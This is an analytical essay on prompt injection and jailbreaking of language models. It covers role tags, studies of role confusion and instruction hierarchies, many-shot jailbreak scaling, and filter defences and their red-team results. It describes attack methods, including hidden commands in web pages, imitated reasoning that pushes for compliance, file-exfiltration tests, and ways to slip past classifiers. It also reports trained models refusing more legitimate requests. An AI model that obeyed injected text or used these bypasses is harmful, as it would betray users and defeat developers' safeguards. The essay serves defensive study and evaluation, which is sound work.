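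Babcock and colleagues classify containment measures by how much effort they take and how much they hinder the system. A light measure takes about as much effort as using a software library, while a heavy one severely hinders a system's performance, development or usefulness. To them, nothing beyond light measures seemed necessary for research in 2016, or likely to be widely adopted. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, add that researchers who find a container too restrictive may break something essential to its security to get on with their work. They see containment as a way to test systems while developers work on making them safe by other means, not as a long-term solution.

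### How far chatbots are from an oracle

Developers of today's chatbots have done the opposite of nearly everything these proposals recommend. They train their models on enormous amounts of human writing, which Chalmers wanted to keep away from a confined system, and they let the public hold long two-way conversations with them. The longest replies could carry as much information as 720,000 choices among eight options. Developers also commonly train models on people's ratings of answers they have read, while the counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Many models can also use tools, so they aren't oracles.

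The early proposals were mostly meant for systems far more intelligent than people, so they don't necessarily apply to every chatbot. But they don't specify how intelligent a system should be before its developers stop letting it converse. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer the wider channel, because customers can do more with an essay than with a "yes" or "no".

Some applications still use narrow channels. A company might use a language model only to sort incoming emails into eight folders, with fixed rules for what its staff do with each folder. The model then outputs three bits per email, which makes it close to a low-bandwidth oracle, even if the same model writes essays for other customers. Only the output is limited, though. The model still reads each email in full, and the sender can try to influence which folder it ends up in.

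## Why can a document steer the model that reads it?

When a model only sorts email into eight folders, the worst a sender can do is get an email put in the wrong one. Someone who writes a document has much more to gain from influencing a model that answers in open-ended text and can use tools.

### One web page, from request to summary

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about a railway station. Near the bottom of the page, someone has added a sentence asking AI assistants to mention that the station café is the best in town. The user doesn't know the sentence is there. This is an attempted prompt injection, though a harmless one, and the assistant handles the request as follows:

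1. The assistant's software starts a text with the developer's instructions and adds the user's request.
2. The model continues the text with some reasoning, then with a request to fetch the page.
3. The software fetches the page and adds its contents, including the sentence about the café.
4. The model continues the text with the summary.

By the last step, the text has four authors, but it is still one sequence of tokens. The café sentence might be 25 of its 10,000 tokens. The model processes that sentence with the same weights and operations as the user's request, so both can affect the summary.

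The software puts role tags between the pieces of text to show who wrote each one. Developers train models to prioritize each piece according to its tag, and they call this ranking the instruction hierarchy.

| Text | Author | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the assistant | Developer | Follow them, even against the user's wishes |
| Request | User | Follow it unless it conflicts with the developer's instructions |
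| Reasoning | Model | Rely on it in later steps |
| Web page | Anyone | Use it as information, but don't obey it |

Outsiders can't normally forge a real tag. The software reserves special tokens for the boundaries between pieces, and if a web page contains the same characters, the software converts them into ordinary tokens. The sequence therefore records where each piece came from. But a tag is only another token in the model's input, and it affects the reply only as far as the model has learned to use it in training.

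*A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the tags to a formatting trick. In 2020, a model given "What is 1+1?" might have continued with "What is 2+2?" instead of an answer. People got answers by writing their text as a dialogue with labelled speakers, a format common in the model's training data. With ChatGPT, OpenAI turned the labels into tags that users could not edit. Developers later added tags for tool results and for reasoning, each to meet an immediate need.

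### How a database avoids the problem

Databases once had a similar weakness. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by surname and pastes whatever a visitor types into a command in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can change what the command does, and may be able to read or delete every customer's record. Security researchers call this SQL injection.

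Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program gives the database a command with a blank where the surname belongs, and passes the visitor's text separately as the value for that blank. The visitor's text cannot change the structure of the command. If it contains SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C warns that developers may never eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection. His reason is that a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model only ever predicts the next token. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve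 it for interview, the model may do so.

David C suggests that developers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority has tricked into misusing its own. The computer scientist Norm Hardy gave the classic example in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a protected directory. A user told it to save output under the name of a billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Programmers can fix such a compiler by making it use the user's permissions for any file the user names. David C sees no equivalent fix for a language model, so he advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use.

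This is sensible advice, but his description of the models is a little too strong. The role tags do mark which parts of the input are instructions and which are data, though nothing forces the model to follow that distinction. Whether training could make a model follow it reliably is an empirical question.

The database comparison is also limited because a parameterised query relies on the programmer knowing beforehand which operation she wants. In many requests to an assistant, the right action depends on what the assistant reads. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) uses a test task in which the user asks the assistant to read the latest email and add a meeting to the calendar if the email names a time and place. A user might also ask an assistant to install a program by following the steps on a web page, which turns the page's text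 into instructions with the user's approval. A fixed rule that tool results are only data would therefore not suit every task.

People handle such cases by judging what fits the situation. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, January 2026), the security experts Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then demands the contents of the cash drawer. The worker refuses because customers have no business asking for that. They call prompt injection unsolvable at one point, but later say that nobody knows whether a model can be immune if it takes trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel. The more cautious statement is better because they don't prove that immunity is impossible.

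### Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning

In ordinary conversations, the style of the text nearly always matches its tag. Text tagged as a user's message usually reads like a question or request, and text tagged as reasoning reads like someone working through a problem. A model could therefore learn to tell the roles apart by style, and training would rarely penalise it for ignoring the tags.

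Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (ICML 2026). They took 250 passages of web text and wrapped each one in five different tags in turn, for the developer, the user, the model's reasoning, its reply and tool output. They ran each version through a model and recorded the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for every token at each layer. Then they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate from a token's hidden state which tag surrounded it. Because the passages were identical under all five tags, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

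They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the average probability that text was reasoning was 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's replies. When they removed every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they tagged the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning scored 85%, and the probability that it was user text was only 2%. If the tags had determined the scores, the score for reasoning should have fallen close to zero.

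Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, meaning that the model's internal processing treats text as coming from a different source than its tag indicates. They also found it in a more realistic test, which used messages from 200 real conversations and four open models. When they tagged users' messages as tool output, as a web page would be, the probes still assigned a 76–88% probability to user text and never more than 20% to tool output.

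Two further experiments connect these measurements to behaviour. In the first, Ye and colleagues took harmful requests and added text that imitated the model's reasoning and argued for complying. These attacks succeeded about 60% of the time across six OpenAI models, while the same requests without the added text almost always failed. In the second, another model reworded the imitated reasoning in ordinary prose but kept its argument, and success fell from 61% to 10%. This is fairly good evidence that the attacks worked mostly because of the style, not the argument. Plainly absurd arguments succeeded about as often as plausible ones.

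The other experiment resembles the railway station example. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page and also had access to a file of simulated passwords. Each page contained the same hidden command to send the file to an outside website. Ye and colleagues varied only the text around the command, in 212 ways, and made 1,000 attempts. They sorted the attempts into bands by how strongly the probe classed the command as user text. The agent leaked the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest band and 70% in the highest.

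The probe's score predicted leaks even after Ye and colleagues allowed for the role that each wrapping claimed. This control mattered because some wrappings explicitly said that the command came from the user, which could have made them better attacks regardless of their score. The researchers used a logistic regression, which models how the chance of success depends on several factors at once. The coefficient for the score was 6.01, so a score ten percentage points higher went with odds of a leak about 1.8 times as high (e^0.601). The probe is therefore a useful predictor, but this doesn't prove that role confusion caused every leak, because a wrapping could have raised both the score and the chance of success in some other way.

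The evidence is also narrower than the paper's general conclusions. The figures of 85%, 83% and 85% come from one conversation with one model, and all 1,000 attempts used that same model on one kind of task. The probes need access to hidden states, so Ye and colleagues could not apply them to closed models such as GPT-5. They report that the leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning. They think these models have learned to discount reasoning that sounds wrong, rather than to use the tags.

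### What models learn instead of the tags

Training a model against attacks can make it appear to understand roles when it doesn't. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed this with GPT-3.5 in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They gave the model restrictions on what it could discuss, a request that broke those restrictions, and a sentence telling it to ignore them. They put this sentence in the developer's instructions in one version and in the user's message in the other. A model that keeps track of roles should be more willing to obey the sentence when it comes from the developer.

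The original model refused 74% of the time when the sentence came from the developer and always when it came from the user. Wang and colleagues then trained the model further on examples of the instruction hierarchy, after which it refused 99.2% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. These nearly equal rates suggest that the model had learned to refuse whenever such a sentence appeared, regardless of who wrote it. The usual tests miss this because they place such sentences only in the user's message, where both versions of the model look almost perfectly safe.

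To find out what models learn in place of roles, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, on harmless examples and tested it on attacks. They found two shortcuts:

- **The type of task.** The training examples included developer instructions for tasks such as checking grammar. The model then tended to obey a request for a grammar check even when it came from the user and conflicted with the developer's instruction. When Wang and colleagues exchanged the developer's text and the user's text, its answers hardly changed.
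- **Closeness to the beginning.** After they added exchanged examples to the training data, the model relied more on position and treated the earliest text as the developer's. In one test it had resisted every attack, but when they put a few general sentences before the main instruction, it resisted fewer than half.

Ye and colleagues found the same dependence on position inside gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text at the start of a sequence scored close to 100% as developer text, while a correctly tagged developer instruction that began 100 tokens later scored about 5%.

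These are mostly small or older models, and newer ones might no longer rely on such shortcuts. Edelman and colleagues tested several of the leading models of 2026 with text that imitates the style and formatting of a user's message, using the office tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing attacks on AI agents. Because a model might refuse a malicious task no matter who asks, they also measured how often it carried out each task when the user actually asked for it.

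| Model | Carried out the task when the user asked | Carried out the task when a tool result contained the imitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For four of the six models, the imitation worked almost as well as a genuine request. In a simpler test with harmless tasks, it succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it succeeded 72.5% of the time. Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any characters into a tool result. Some real tools would filter out some of those characters, so these figures may overstate the danger to a well-built product.

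They also tested the two cues separately, using content that suggested the wrong author in one set of conversations and formatting that did so in another. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes when the content was misleading, while Gemini 3.6 Flash hardly ever did in that case but failed when the formatting was misleading. Style is therefore only part of the explanation, and how much it explains varies by model. When they trained another model, Qwen3.5-27B, to resist one kind of imitation, it gained little or no resistance to the other.

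These failures are odd because the correct rule is simple. A model only has to find the most recent genuine boundary token and read the role that follows it, and Edelman and colleagues point out that even a two-layer network can do this. But in ordinary training conversations, style and formatting also give the right answer, so training doesn't favour the correct rule. Edelman and colleagues regard the failure as one of generalisation. They accept that training on such imitations may entirely solve this type of attack in future models, although it wouldn't guarantee that a model had learned the correct rule. This is more hopeful than David C's "inherently", at least for attacks that depend on impersonating the user.

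### Recognising a command and acting on it

A model might carry out a command even when it has the information that the command is only data. Ye and colleagues think the failure comes from how models represent roles, but other experiments suggest this is not the whole explanation.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, wrote pairs of user messages that contained the same command, such as a sum to calculate. One message asked the model to execute the command, and the other asked it to summarise a note containing it. They trained probes to distinguish the two cases and made sure the probes could not rely on quotation marks. Given one message of each type, the probes ranked them correctly about 92% of the time for both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only features such as length and punctuation did no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

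So these models do represent the difference between a command to carry out and a command to read about, at least when the user's wording makes it plain. Yu and colleagues then changed the part of Qwen's hidden state that corresponds to this difference. In layers 8 to 16, the change never altered the model's choice of tool, although probes could already detect the difference there. In layers 18 to 22, it altered 82–98% of choices. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the smaller Qwen3-4B. A probe could detect an attack in the early layers, but interventions before layer 19 hardly affected whether the model complied.

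These results are compatible with the probe scores of Ye and colleagues, who studied text that resembles one role and carries the tag of another. But they mean that better recognition of roles might not be enough, since a later stage of processing must also use it. Both sets of experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so it is uncertain whether the same layers, or any clear division between stages, would appear in a system like Claude Opus 5.

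### Building the boundary into the model

If tags are too weak a signal, developers could attach the role to every token instead of marking only the start of each piece. A language model receives a position number with each token, and Wang and colleagues left a gap of 256 or 512 between the numbers for the developer's text and those for the user's. The gap reduced the model's reliance on both shortcuts in most of their tests. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating instructions from data through the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model.

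Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, go further and replace the single sequence with parallel streams for the developer's text, the user's text and the model's own replies. Without any training against attacks, their model resisted prompt injection better than an ordinary model trained on the same data in nearly every test. Edelman and colleagues caution that no one has tested either this design or the position gap against imitations of the special boundary tokens. Both are research prototypes, and good results on existing attacks don't show how well they would resist attacks designed for them.

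Even a perfect boundary would only stop the model from following commands in a document. A summary has to depend on the page, so an author who lies about the station café can still get the lie into the summary. In the calendar task, a sender can get a false appointment added by naming a time and place. Ye and colleagues also speculate, but haven't tested, that an enthusiastic product page with no instructions in it could make an assistant more enthusiastic in tone and more likely to recommend buying.

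### How direct is the access?

Someone who writes a document can influence a model's processing without permission from the user or the developer. The model only has to read the document, so the writer doesn't need an account with the service or any contact with the user. In this sense, language does give outsiders direct access, and the experiments support this for both leading and small models.

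But a document's writer can't control the model's processing at will. The weights stay the same, and the model is also influenced by the developer's and user's text, which the writer usually can't see. In the password experiment, even the most successful group of attempts failed 30% of the time. The AgentDojo results suggest another limit, because a writer who passes for the user gets roughly the user's authority. Claude Opus 5 left about seven in ten of the malicious tasks undone whether or not the request really came from the user. Imitated reasoning is more worrying because it led models to answer requests they would have refused from a user.

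An open input alone makes prompt injection possible, as the email sorter shows. The output and the tools determine what an attacker can gain. If the assistant in the railway station example can only write to the user, the hidden sentence can at worst produce a misleading or offensive summary. If the assistant can also read the user's files and send email, a hidden sentence could make it send those files to a stranger.

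## Does more input give more control over a model?

The hidden sentence about the station café took up 25 of the 10,000 tokens in the assistant's input. If the danger of an open interface comes from its bandwidth, an outsider who could write all 10,000 tokens, or a million, should have far more influence over the model.

More input should give more control over a model, because language models can pick up a task from examples in their input, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a model receives a list of English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word. It will usually continue with the French for that word, although nobody has told it to translate or changed its weights. Researchers first demonstrated this in OpenAI's GPT-3, and more examples generally lead to better answers. Someone can also exploit this ability by showing a model examples of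 an assistant behaving badly.

### How evidence adds up

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical account of why longer prompts might have more influence. They treat a model as a mixture of two components, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly in some respect, such as politeness:

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

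P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and good components assign to a text, and α is the bad component's weight before the model receives any input. Safety training makes α small. The components could, for example, correspond to different sources of training text, and they needn't be separate parts of the network.

A prompt changes the weights according to Bayes' rule. If the prompt is more probable under the bad component than under the good one, the odds of the bad component rise by the ratio P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt). Suppose α is one in a million and every token in the prompt is twice as probable under the bad component:

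| Tokens in the prompt | Odds multiplied by | Weight of the bad component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 51% |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 99.9% |

If better training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about ten more tokens.

Wolf and colleagues measure prompt length in sentences instead of tokens. They prove that for any α above zero, some prompt of (1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4) sentences makes the model behave almost as badly as its bad component. Here ε sets how close the two behaviors are, and β is the least evidence a sentence adds on average, so each sentence typically multiplies the odds of the bad component by about e^β or more.

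The mixture by itself proves little, because any probability distribution can be split into two in this way. The result depends on β staying above zero however long the prompt becomes, an assumption that Wolf and colleagues call β-distinguishability. Suppose instead that the first token doubles the odds of the bad component, the next multiplies them by the square root of 2, the next by the fourth root, and so on. The odds would never rise more than fourfold, so an attacker who started at one in a million could not get past four in a million with a prompt of any length. The proof also assumes that the bad component keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt contains.

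The theorem proves only that a suitable prompt exists, so a long prompt may not have this effect. By the same equation, a long document makes the model safer if its sentences are more probable under the good component.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta. They couldn't extract an actual bad component, so they trained a copy of the model to be disagreeable and gave the original model text that the copy had written. From how the two models' predictions converged, they estimated a tipping point of about three sentences, and the original's behaviour changed after roughly that many. Their wider estimates for Llama models were 18–30 for ln 1/α and 5–20 for β, which would put the tipping point between one and six sentences.

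These figures fit poorly with the claim about bandwidth. In the theory, influence grows with the length of the input, but on these estimates it stops growing within a paragraph's worth of text. This kind of attacker would gain almost nothing from having a window of a million tokens instead of 1,000.

### When the model answers back

In a conversation, the model's own replies become part of its input. If it begins by refusing, the refusal is evidence for the good component, and the user's text has to outweigh it. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Wolf and colleagues prove that the user can still make the model misbehave, but the amount of text that guarantees this grows with the amount the model writes. With the values they measured for disagreeable behaviour, each sentence of the model's replies adds about 1.5 sentences to what the user must write, so a five-sentence refusal would add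 seven or eight.

A long conversation doesn't automatically give the user more control than one long message. The effect could also reverse once the model gives a bad answer, because that answer becomes evidence for the bad component. Developers can use the same mechanism. When Wolf and colleagues put standard instructions for good behaviour before the prompt, Llama 2's behaviour changed about one sentence later than it did without them.

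Nothing in the equation is specific to text. A picture or a recording can also be more probable under one component than the other, and its influence would depend on the ratio of those two probabilities, not on its size in bits.

### The power law of 2024

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested how well a jailbreak works when the input has room for hundreds of examples. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The examples here were exchanges in an invented dialogue where an assistant answered harmful requests, and the attacker's actual request followed them. The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. The success rate on harmful requests was still rising at the longest inputs tested, which were nearly 70,000 tokens.

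They also compared five models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) on yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make all five give the harmful answers. Their graphs show the number of examples on the horizontal axis and the negative log-probability of the harmful answer on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. A lower value means a more probable answer. With enough examples the points fall on a straight line, which indicates a power law:

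negative log-probability = C × n^(−s) + K

Here n is the number of examples, the exponent s sets how quickly the model learns from them, C sets the starting level, and K is a floor the curve approaches. The line is straight only when K is zero. If s were ½ and K zero, four times as many examples would halve the negative log-probability, for instance from 10 (one chance in 22,000) to 5 (one in 148).

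Harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, followed the same kind of law. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary of the research, therefore treats the attack as a special case of in-context learning. That makes the attack harder to prevent, because users want models to learn from examples. Larger versions of Claude 2.0 had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples to learn either harmless tasks or harmful behavior.

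Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised C but left s almost unchanged, even when they trained models on the attack itself. Attackers then needed more examples, but adding examples still helped. But a short warning placed before and after an input with 205 examples cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, so the amount of input does not determine the outcome by itself.

### Does the pattern still hold?

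Later experiments confirm that the effect of examples accumulates, but they give less support to the power law. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted four formulas to results from seven models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The power law had an average error of 16.8% of the mean probability, compared with 16.0% to 16.4% for the other three. They then applied one of those three, a Bayesian formula based on a similar idea to the mixture above, to Llama 3.1 8B. They found that training the model to follow instructions had lowered the initial probability of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought the behaviour back. They don't claim that models use Bayes' rule, because formulas with no such basis fit just as well.

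Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used a similar formula in which each new example adds less evidence than the last. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no personality questions, with up to 128 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results that weren't used to fit it. Diminishing evidence was therefore still enough to change the model's answers, so the weak point in Wolf and colleagues' theorem didn't protect this model.

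The change is also sudden. Suppose the log-odds of bad behaviour start at −10 and rise by the square root of the number of examples. The probability of a bad answer is then 0.7% after 25 examples, 50% after 100 and 99.3% after 225. Someone who tested such a model with 25 examples would think it was safe. Bigelow and colleagues could predict the tipping point well, but only after fitting the formula to a model's behaviour on that kind of question.

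Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with much longer inputs, up to 128,000 tokens. When the input also contained instructions meant to undermine the model's training, the attack success rate typically rose at first, fell as the input grew, and rose again near the maximum length. Total length affected the success rate more than the number of examples or their content did.

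This is the best evidence that the amount of input matters in itself, and it doesn't fit the theory of accumulating evidence very well. If the content of the examples makes little difference, the model probably isn't learning bad behaviour from them. More likely, its safety training, like its recall, works less reliably on very long inputs. But the fall in the middle means that adding text can also make an attack less effective. Kim and colleagues used only 50 harmful requests, and their finding about content conflicts with that of Anil and colleagues, whose attack failed when all the examples came from a single unrelated topic. Kim and colleagues suggest that the different sources of the examples may explain the disagreement.

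Countermeasures have also improved since 2024. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks that ended with a proper refusal. They also removed role tags that an attacker might put in the input. Together, the two measures greatly flattened the curve, and on some datasets further examples no longer helped the attacker. After the training, attacks with up to 48 examples almost never succeeded. The model could still learn harmless tasks from examples, and it refused fewer innocent requests than before.

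This contradicts the earlier finding that training does not change the exponent. The difference may be that Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with at most ten examples, while Ackerman and Panickssery used up to 65. But Ackerman and Panickssery tested only one small model, with a window of about 8,000 tokens. On one dataset the slope remained, and they estimated that the attack would start working again at about 32,000 tokens, four times that window. None of these experiments used the leading models of 2026, so they don't establish how those models respond to a full window.

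### Amount or meaning?

Very short inputs can also succeed. Ye and colleagues fitted their imitated reasoning into a single message, and it worked mostly because of its style, so more text in another style would probably not have helped much.

More context can make a model safer, because it helps show what a request is for. A question about disabling a car alarm is easier to judge if the conversation includes a mechanic's work order for that car. But the model usually can't check whether the work order is genuine, and a thief could invent one. Extra context therefore helps most when it comes from a source the person asking doesn't control, such as the developer's instructions or a company's records.

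Quantity matters in some cases. An attack that needs 256 examples is impossible in a context window that holds 20, and the large windows that developers introduced in 2023 made it practical. But the amount of input is a poor guide to how much it influences the model. Three well-chosen sentences changed Llama 2's behaviour, a short warning cancelled most of the effect of 205 examples, and longer inputs sometimes weakened an attack. In all these cases, the model uses its input as information about what to do next. A chess program doesn't, so it would still only play chess after receiving a million positions in a row.

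The claim therefore holds mainly for how open an interface is, although longer inputs add to the risk. This means an operator gains only limited protection by accepting only short inputs. A cap of 1,000 tokens would stop an attack that needs hundreds of examples, but not a short one like the sentence about the café. It would also prevent the model from summarising a long report.

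## Can training, filters or system design make an open text interface safe?

Developers mostly rely on safeguards that leave the interface open, rather than capping the input. They train models to resist bad instructions, run filters that check requests and replies, and design the surrounding software so that text from outsiders can't determine its actions. OpenAI, for example, combines trained refusals with classifiers and later detection of abuse.

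### Training a model to rank its instructions

Model developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the application developer above the user and the user above tool results. In some training examples, the instructions are compatible. If the application developer asks for answers in French and the user asks for a poem, the model should write a poem in French. In other examples, the instructions conflict, as when a web page tells the model to forget the user's question, and the model learns to reply as if the page hadn't contained that sentence. If every example were a conflict, the model might learn to ignore everyone except the application developer.

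OpenAI reports that such training raised GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between developer and user from 0.83 to 0.95 out of 1. Its score on conflicts between the developer's instructions and the system-level rules above them stayed at 0.86. The training also slightly lowered the model's win rate in chat comparisons with the older model o1, from 71% to 66%. In Anthropic's tests on coding tasks related to cyberattacks, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

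Attackers keep inventing new wordings, so developers also train models against automated attackers. OpenAI uses a system called GPT-Red to generate attacks for the model to practise on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety-test report, says that the share of attacks of this kind in third-party content that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, making failures about 18 times rarer. The model resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for an earlier model, which resisted attacks in the chat better than attacks that came through tools.

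### Success rates when attackers can try again

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the attacker gets. The security firm Gray Swan tests models with a collection of strong prompt injections, and developers report the chance that at least one of several attempts works. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results for that model. Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for newer models in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

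| Model | Who reported the test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | – | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 27.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 8.5% within 15 |

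GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's test than in Anthropic's, so the two tests probably aren't equally hard. Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Within each test, though, the newer models clearly did better.

If each attack on a model succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that resists 99% of attacks would therefore have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of failing at least once against someone who tried 100 times.

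Real attempts are not independent. At 4.7% per attempt, the formula predicts that attackers would succeed against Opus 4.5 in 38% of cases within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. One likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time in half of all situations and never in the rest. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a success within 100 attempts is only about 43% overall, and 87% in the vulnerable half. The formula therefore overestimates the risk in the average case and underestimates it in the cases an attacker would most like to find.

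The success rate of attacks also depends on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reported that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a success by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. VentureBeat also reported that an attacker that adapted to the model's responses succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 even when it was coding, in 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

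The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%, by the same calculation as for Rutt's million test prompts. The scenarios also can't represent attacks that nobody had thought of. The measured rate depends heavily on which attacks testers choose and allow: Opus 5 carried out about 30% of the malicious tasks when Edelman and colleagues imitated a user's message, compared with 0.2% in Gray Swan's test. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that published defences generally fail against attackers who adapt to them.

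Training therefore makes attacks much rarer but doesn't limit what a new attack could achieve. A model can also learn shortcuts from training instead of the ranking itself, as the experiments with role tags showed.

### Filters that read the request and the reply

A filter leaves the model as it is and checks the text that passes through. The best documented examples are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, designed mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method works as follows:

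1. Developers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the filter should block and what it should allow. For chemistry, it might allow explanations of school experiments but block advice on buying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model writes thousands of requests and replies for each category. Software then varies them by translating and rewording them and by adding known jailbreaks.
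3. Developers train one classifier to judge requests and another to judge replies. The second gives a new score after every token, so it can stop a reply halfway through.

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, whose results are easily confused. They invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 took an active part. The attackers needed a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of work, nobody found one that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary requests to Claude, too many for a commercial product.

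The second version was practical. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the unguarded model and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons from 86% to below 5%. Some of these jailbreaks used methods absent from the training data, but the hundreds of people who attacked the prototype never tested this version.

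*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that attackers later found in classifiers of this kind. Attackers can scatter pieces of a harmful question through a long computer program and ask the model to put them together, so that the request looks harmless to the input filter. They can also have the model answer in riddles or code words, so that the reply looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the request.

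Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. To save money, they then put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final system, a probe reads the hidden states of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier. Anthropic paid people to attack each version by trying to get answers to eight target questions. In the table, a flaw is high-risk if it produced substantial answers to more than five of them.

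| System | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Share of real requests refused | Computing cost, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

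The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' cost, not of the cost of running the model. If the older classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running the model, the new system would add less than 1%. That saving is large and convincing, but the gain in security is less certain because it is estimated from only one known flaw in the final system. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 flaws on average, but still with about a 12% chance of turning up one or none.

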